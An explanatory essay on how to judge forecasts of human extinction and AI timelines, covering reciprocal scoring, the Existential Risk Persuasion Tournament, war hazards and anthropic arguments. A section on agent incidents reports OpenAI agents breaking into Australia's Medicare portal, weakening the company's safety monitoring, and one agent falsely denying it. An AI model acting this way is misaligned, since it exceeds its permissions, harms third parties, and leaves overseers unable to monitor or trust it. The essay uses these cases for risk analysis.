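Metaculus, a forecasting site that awards points instead of money, has had a question on human extinction by 2100 since November 2017 (jzima 2017). The site's forecasters put the chance at 1%. A comment on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking remark that the best strategy is to give the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster collects the points if humanity survives and nobody will care if it does not. The commenter suspects that some users take this advice seriously.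 The 1% forecast suggests that many do not, though those who do could still lower the number.

Metaculus also asks about smaller catastrophes that would leave people to score the answers. Its forecasters give a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. In its Ragnarök series, Metaculus (2022) asks how likely a particular kind of catastrophe would be to reduce the population by at least 95%. Metaculus forecasters also give a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. If extinction would nearly always happen that way, these forecasts imply about a 4.5% chance of the population falling that low. Anyone who finds 4.5% implausible must then reject at least one of the forecasts that imply it.

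Smaller catastrophes test only part of an extinction forecast. A forecaster who is right about how often wars kill a tenth of humanity could still be badly wrong about how often such a war would kill everyone.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully, your best estimate of the truth is also your best guess at their answer.

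The paper illustrates the method with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Any of these answers wins if everyone gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and that careful modelling leads to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

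The method gives people a reason to ignore facts that the other group is unlikely to know. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues advise organisers to keep membership secret.

A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that could be checked at the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. Some could win a prize for a good Brier score, and others, under reciprocal scoring, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew its prizes would be given out at random. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring and Brier scoring produced about equally accurate forecasts, and both beat the control group.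 On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring.

This test was easier than forecasting extinction because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. For extinction, neither group's forecasts would ever be scored against the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes the experiment as closer to a different technique, in which a trusted forecast stands in for the outcome.

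In August 2020, Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of skilled forecasters how many Americans COVID-19 would kill under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in very similar orders, but their median forecast was too low. They predicted 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. About 379,000 people died in 2020, and another 317,000 had died by late September 2021. Reciprocal scoring rewards two groups for agreeing even when they share a mistake.

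### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. In a joint post with the institute, Hadshar describes four stages in which participants worked with teams, refined their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The organisers also paid prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates found most useful.

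The two groups gave very different median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction forecasts is almost the same for both risks. The experts' figure is 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and 7.9 times for AI. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake.

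Four months of discussion moved neither group much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they wouldn't be embarrassed if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong. Participants also gave practical explanations. One superforecaster, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant often waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then.

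The make-up of the groups may also explain some of the gap. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that three superforecasters declined to take part because they did not think the risks were serious. He also said that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks.

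Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' extinction forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0001 and the experts' 0.0036. But the superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts gave it 94%, so someone who began with equal confidence in both forecasts should end up only 51% confident in the superforecasters' forecast.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if that skill carried over to predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that it does. Superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

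### Whether near-term accuracy helps

Another approach is to score the same people on nearer events and trust the long-range forecasts of whoever does best. By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

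Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, none of which happened. On such questions, the rule works like the forecaster who always says 0%, so its success over three years is weak evidence that the risks are low.

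The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Knowing who has been accurate so far therefore helps little in choosing between estimates of 1% and 6%. More questions will resolve in 2030.

Near-term questions would be more useful if people who disagree about the distant future also disagreed about the next few years. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. One side put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would narrow the gap, but the answer to even the best question would narrow it by only about one percentage point on average.

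### Judging a forecast without a score

A reader can still check how a forecaster has done on unlikely events that leave witnesses. If the forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 such events, about five should have happened. This tests whether they can tell 1% from 5%, but not whether they can tell one in 10,000 from one in a million. As Karger points out, if people forecast events with a one in a billion chance, probably none will happen, so nobody will learn whose forecasts were best.

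The wording of a question can also change the forecast. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the institute had not tested this in the tournament. Readers may want to ask whether a forecaster would give the same answer in both forms.

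Forecasts for different dates should also be consistent. The superforecasters' median chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity was 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Those figures imply an annual risk of about 0.07% until 2050 and 0.045% afterwards, so the reader can ask why the risk would fall by a third. If the chance of any nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the earlier rate also implies that about one nuclear war in seven would kill that many people, a proportion the forecaster should be able to defend.

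Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and would lower it to 3% if the United States and Russia signed a new arms treaty by 2030. If they give the treaty a 30% chance, they should expect to raise the forecast to about 4.4% if it isn't signed by then, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 4%. Someone who would lower the forecast after good news but not raise it without that news is inconsistent.

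When two groups still disagree, Karger recommends testing the decision with both estimates. If a policy to prevent nuclear war is worth its cost at an extinction risk of 0.074%, it is also worth its cost at 0.55%, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the policy is worth its cost only at the higher estimate, the decision depends on which group is right, and scoring their forecasts won't settle that in time.

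## Applying the method to AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most forecasters get the date by extending a recent trend, as in the fusion example, so readers need to know which trend they extended and whether the date assumes that no war, pandemic or other interruption occurs. Several timelines from 2026 are so short that they leave little time for an interruption.

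### Three timelines from 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by comparing AI with humans. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

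In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both extended a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which METR, a non-profit research group, measures by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo thought this length was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5.

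Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, so by August the AI Futures Project had looked for other trends. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was already 2 and expected an automated coder to arrive when it reached 20. He expected the gain, which is uplift minus 1, to double every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would give November 2027, but they cover only seven months, and the group thinks employees probably overestimate the gain.

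In November the group shortened its forecast again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

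These dates assume that nothing slows AI development down. In August the AI Futures Project admitted it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some members had assumed there would be none. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A war that cut off the supply of chips would presumably break the August assumption, so the dates don't account for that possibility.

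METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR's model extrapolates growth in computing and software and does not include war as an input. METR objects that the larger model is too sensitive to the parameter that controls whether growth in task length speeds up. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

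The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026. The institute counts a system as AGI if it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost.

The institute asks panellists for the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year they expect this, assuming it happens. A war that ended AI research for good would lower the chance without changing the expected year, while a war that delayed research would make the expected year later. The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AI research not ending for good, but readers cannot tell whether panellists allowed for a delay unless somebody asks them.

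The AI Futures Project's date is more than 20 years earlier than this one. Different definitions do not explain the gap, because TED-AI has to beat the best experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Recent scores favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

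But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings concern only how fast AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect TED-AI much later usually think it will need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect, and METR's findings are not evidence against that. A forecaster can reasonably expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still put TED-AI years later.

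### How far a war would move the dates

A war between the United States and China is probably the interruption that matters most, because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (May 2025), the blogger Anatoly Karlin reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 13% chance of such a war before 2035. Spread evenly over the 9.6 years from then until 2035, that is a hazard rate of about 1.45% a year. Karlin's own range, before he adds any effect of AI, is 10% to 50% by 2050, or 0.4% to 2.8% a year.

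The AI trends cover only a few years and include no war between great powers, so adding the hazard of such a war does not double-count it. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by perhaps five years. Some critics expect a war to speed AI up, because the Second World War sped up the development of computers. Karlin replies that the American economy was then about three times the size of Germany's, which left room for ambitious projects, whereas China's economy is now about as large as America's. He also expects drones and other weapons to use up whatever chips the surviving factories could make.

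To apply the competing-risks formula, we assume that each timeline gives a 50% chance of its milestone by its stated date, with a constant hazard rate until then. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for TED-AI is a 50% chance by the end of 2027, 13 months from December 2026, which implies a hazard rate of 0.64 a year. Adding the hazard of war lowers the 50% to 49.7% and makes the median date four days later.

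| Timeline | Median date | Chance of no US–China war before then | Shift if a war delays AI five years | Shift if a war ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | End of 2027 | 98% | 4 days | 4 days |
| METR, 99% automation of AI research | Mid-2032 | 92% | 3.5 months | 3.6 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | Mid-2050 | 71% | 1.5 years | 7.6 years |

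The last row assumes that the hazard of war stays the same after 2035, a period Metaculus did not ask about. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war that ends the work would by itself move the 2027 date by about a day and the 2050 date by two years.

A much higher chance of war would still have little effect on the nearest date. Karlin also cites a 12% chance, from the prediction market Polymarket, that China would invade Taiwan before the end of 2025, or about 21% a year. The invasion did not happen. If that annual rate were right for the coming year, and every invasion stopped AI research, the median for TED-AI would move by about ten weeks.

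Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar describes a December 2026 panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, that gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by at least a year. When Oscar added the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's, the median date became 7 to 9 months later, a shift about 60 times as large as the one from the war. That calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is close or far away, though governments may be more willing to act when they think it is close.

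War raises the same problem. Karlin argues that the race to build AI makes war more likely, because a country that is falling behind has a reason to resort to sabotage. If so, the hazard of war is highest in the histories where AI is nearest, which violates the formula's assumption that the hazard and the arrival of AI are independent.

Karlin's estimate of a five-year delay also depends on the war coming before AI substantially speeds up its own development. In May 2025 he thought the leading companies had probably not reached that point. If AI has now sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, a war next year would probably delay AI by less than he thought, unless it also destroyed the data centres.

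For 2027, a forecaster should therefore spend more time on model error than on war. A group has good reason to doubt its model if it gave less than a 4% chance to something that happened within three months. METR's one disputed parameter moves the date by 21 years, more than any war in the table does.

### Expecting a catastrophe that delays AI

Karlin's essay is mainly an argument that a war or similar catastrophe is more likely than ordinary forecasts suggest. He extends the idea of an anthropic shadow from the past into the future, and the argument goes roughly like this:

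1. You should reason as if your present moment of experience were a random draw from all the moments that observers ever have. Philosophers call this the strong self-sampling assumption.
2. If AI kills everyone, there are no later observers. If humanity gets through, there may be an enormous number, including people in simulations of our own time.
3. You are therefore probably in a history that gets through.
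4. AI is near, dangerous and hard to make safe, so most histories in which AI arrives on schedule end in extinction.
5. The histories that get through are then mostly ones in which something delayed AI, so you should expect a catastrophe short of extinction before the early 2030s.

Karlin thinks the delay would probably come from a war over Taiwan or from an act of bioterrorism that people link to AI, making AI taboo. He explicitly assumes, for the sake of argument, that the anthropic reasoning is valid. He accepts that if it is not, people might simply build the AI and "banally die". He also allows that AI might turn out safe by itself or be decades away, or that waiting might be more dangerous than going ahead.

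To test the argument, suppose there are 1,000 possible histories, and a war delays AI in 50 of them. AI turns out well in 15 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950. When it turns out well, 1,000 times as many people live in total as when it doesn't.

| Reasoning | Chance of the war |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 5% |
| SIA | 5% |
| SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | 3.9% |
| Taking it as given that AI turns out well | 14% |

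Under SIA, a history with 1,000 times as many people gets 1,000 times the weight. But only one in 1,000 of its people lives before AI, as we do, so the two effects cancel. SSA gives no extra weight to large histories, and our early position counts against them. This is the Doomsday Argument again, and it slightly lowers the chance of the war because the war makes a good outcome more likely. Neither rule supports Karlin's conclusion, because he counts the many future observers but leaves out how unusual it would be to live before nearly all of them.

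The argument might still work if future people run vast numbers of simulations of our time. Histories that turn out well would then contain far more people with exactly our experiences, so SIA would favour those histories. With enough simulations, the chance of the war would approach 14%. But nearly everyone with our experiences would be inside a simulation, and whether a war happens there would depend on what its makers chose to simulate.

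Even the 14% is less than three times the ordinary forecast, because in this example a war only triples the chance that AI turns out well. The war becomes likely only if AI would almost never turn out well without one. If just one of the 950 histories without a war turned out well, 15 of the 16 good histories, or 94%, would include a war. Karlin's argument therefore depends on AI being nearly certain to kill everyone if it arrives on schedule, but much less likely to do so after a delay.

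Karlin himself doubts the second part. He expects a catastrophe on that scale to bring dark and conspiratorial politics, and thinks people might not use the extra years to make AI safe, in which case the delay would only postpone extinction.

Turchin, who defends the anthropic shadow elsewhere, raised a similar objection in a comment on Karlin's essay. He pointed out that the war would have to create a world whose observers greatly outnumber everyone who lived before it. He thought this would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilisation, and that a five-year delay would not be enough. About 130 million people are born each year, so 1,000 years would add about 130 billion people, slightly more than have ever been born. Five years would add less than 1% of that number. Turchin suggested that constant drone warfare might hold civilisation near its present level, because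 drones could destroy large data centres and chip factories while small workshops kept building more drones.

This objection is strongest if AI kills everyone whenever it arrives, because then all the extra observers must live during the delay. Karlin could answer that they would live after the delay, once people had made AI safe. But his argument would then depend on people using those few years well, and he doubts they would.

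Another commenter, Ape in the coat, objected to the whole approach. The commenter argued that nobody would take seriously a claim that a God-given power of the soul protected civilisation from extinction, and that calling the power an anthropic effect did not improve the claim. Turchin replied that life has survived four billion years of asteroids, eruptions and changes in the Sun's brightness, which he called an anthropic miracle. Ape in the coat answered that selection effects explain this no better than divine intervention does. The comparison with a God-given power is a fair description of Karlin's conclusion, which Karlin himself compares to living in a world where prophecy is real, but it does not show which step of his argument fails.

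The argument against the anthropic shadow applies only partly to forecasts of the future. Thomas and Crisford showed that when people estimate a past rate, the effect of having survived cancels the effect of seeing only a survivor's record. There is no record of the future, so this cancellation doesn't occur there. Taylor's result that SSA and SIA agree assumed that every remaining possibility contains the same number of people. Possible futures contain very different numbers, so the two rules can disagree, as they do in the table.

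Taking survival as given is an even clearer mistake when forecasting the future than when studying the past. Both sides of the dispute about the Cold War know that humanity survived it, but nobody knows whether humanity will survive AI. In Crisford's game, a player about to pull the trigger would be wrong to expect the gun to jam just because only a survivor could remember the shot.

People can also check Karlin's theory as time passes. Suppose it implied a 90% chance of an AI-delaying catastrophe between May 2025 and the end of 2031, at a constant rate. The chance of reaching December 2026 without one would then be about 58%, so the lack of one so far counts slightly against the theory. Forecasters should estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan from ordinary evidence about China, Taiwan and the United States.

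### No AI disaster so far

People sometimes argue that AI cannot be very dangerous because it has not yet caused a disaster. Under the rules for an empty record, the strength of this argument depends on when the record starts. If it starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it covers four years without a disaster, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 20% chance of one next year. If it starts in 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave the field its name, it covers 70 years and the chance is 1.4%.

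Neither figure is very useful, because both assume a constant hazard rate. The AI systems of 1956 could not have caused a catastrophe, so counting the early years of AI is like counting the years before 1945 as evidence about nuclear war.

Suppose instead that the hazard doubles every year as AI improves. This year's hazard is then half of next year's, last year's was a quarter, and so on. The hazards of all years so far add up to no more than next year's, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. A record with no catastrophe, however long, is therefore no stronger evidence about the hazard than one catastrophe-free year at next year's rate.

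Such a record can hardly distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one. The chance of a past without a disaster is about 90% if next year's hazard is 10%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%, so the record favours the safer world by only 1.1 to 1. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the record rules out only hazards that would make a disaster next year at least 95% likely.

The hazard might not follow this pattern. It could be zero until AI reaches some level of ability and then jump, in which case the years without a catastrophe are no evidence about the hazard after the jump. It could also fall if safeguards improve faster than AI does. A record without catastrophes is consistent with all three patterns, so a forecaster who believes either alternative needs evidence about AI systems and safeguards.

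The forecast does not need a separate correction for an AI disaster that would have killed everyone. By Thomas's argument, our survival is ordinary evidence against the risk of such a disaster, but it is weak evidence because the record is short and covers less capable systems.

The record of no AI catastrophe so far is also a poor answer to people who expect danger soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano is worried about systems more capable than those in the record. Even another year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against a forecast of danger soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a takeover next year and another gives 0.1%. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would still be 47% confident in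 the more worried forecaster after a year without a takeover.

### Agent incidents as close calls

The AI record contains more events if it includes incidents in which nobody was seriously hurt. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Forecasters might hope to use these cases as they use nuclear false alarms.

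Counting incidents does not give a reliable estimate of the risk of catastrophe. By Laplace's rule, 19 incidents without a catastrophe give a 1 in 21 chance that the next one becomes a catastrophe. If all 19 happened within a year, that implies about 0.9 catastrophes a year, which is implausibly high. As with the ten-month record since the last arms treaty expired, the record is so short that the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

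To use an incident as a close call, a forecaster has to describe how it would have led to the catastrophe. The steps are clear for the submarine B-59, which would have launched a torpedo and drawn American retaliation. They are much harder to describe for many agent incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor. A forecaster of data breaches would count this as an actual event, but it was hardly a close call for human extinction.

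Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October came closer to catastrophe. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. To cause a catastrophe, an unmonitored agent would still have had to try something very harmful, be able to do it, and get past every other safeguard. Nobody has measured how likely those steps are, and the chances probably differ between models.

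Old AI incidents are harder to use than old nuclear ones because later agents may be more capable. A 2026 agent that disables its monitoring might do little damage only because it lacks the ability, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about a more capable agent in 2028. As with nuclear false alarms, the number of known incidents also depends on how much the systems' owners choose to reveal. If OpenAI publishes more cases next year, its agents may be behaving worse, more people may be using them, or the company may be more open.

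The incidents are more useful as the first step in an event tree, as burst tyres were for Concorde. A company could record how often agents exceed their instructions, how often monitoring catches them, and how both rates change from one model to the next. It would still have to estimate the later steps in other ways, such as tests in which researchers tempt an agent to cause harm in a simulated setting.

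### Evolution as evidence about AI

Selection effects also matter for an older argument about AI timelines. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding, so engineers who can plan ought to be able to produce it too. The philosopher David Chalmers made a version of this argument in 2010. Some forecasters have gone further and used the amount of computation evolution performed as an upper limit on what AI could need.

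*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines an objection to this that Bostrom's primer had already illustrated. The objection is that every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely intelligence evolves.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten under the easy hypothesis, and on one in a million under the hard one. Whether our existence favours the easy hypothesis depends on how many suitable planets there are.

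| | One suitable planet | A billion suitable planets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 100,000 to 1 for easy | Even odds |
| SIA | 100,000 to 1 for easy | 100,000 to 1 for easy |

With a single planet, intelligent life is 100,000 times as likely to exist if it evolves easily. With a billion planets, it exists either way, on about 100 million planets if evolving it is easy and about 1,000 if it is hard. Under SSA, our existence then gives no reason to prefer the easy hypothesis. Under SIA it still does, because there would be 100,000 times as many planets with observers if that hypothesis were true. The same happens when many planets face the same unknown chance of an eruption.

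SIA therefore removes the objection completely, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain of it. One reader who discussed the paper online did not count this against SIA and thought the lesson was to avoid using infinity carelessly. Forecasters who find that answer unconvincing will not want their conclusions about the feasibility of AI to depend on SIA.

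Under SSA, Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that we would not be certain to see just because we exist. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities. Crows and octopuses can solve problems, but their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and humans could have existed even if both had remained simple. Their intelligence therefore suggests that getting from a basic nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. It does not show how hard the steps before those lineages split were, or the last steps to language and science, which only our lineage has taken.

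The timing of evolution is also evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose that intelligence required ten very unlikely steps and that the Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years. On planets where all ten happened, they would typically be about 500 million years apart, however unlikely each one was. There is about a 1% chance that the last two would fall within 6 million years of each other, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. So the change from ape to human probably did not include two such steps. It may have included one, because observers are likely to appear soon after the last step.

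These considerations weaken the objection under SSA but do not remove it, and they leave the problem of computing power unsolved. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an online reference page, Shulman and Bostrom calculated that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to match the computing power of evolution as a whole. Even that would not be enough if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, because engineers copying the process would have to run it about a million times on average before it worked. The computation that evolution performed on Earth is therefore not a safe upper limit on the computation they would need.

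But engineers do not have to copy evolution, and a step that was nearly impossible for evolution may be easy for someone who can study the result. The strongest evidence that they can succeed now comes from AI systems themselves. Shulman asks for the probability of AI at 2040, 2100 and 3000 in his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* The AI Futures Project and METR now argue about 2027 and 2032, and they extrapolate from trends in what AI can do.
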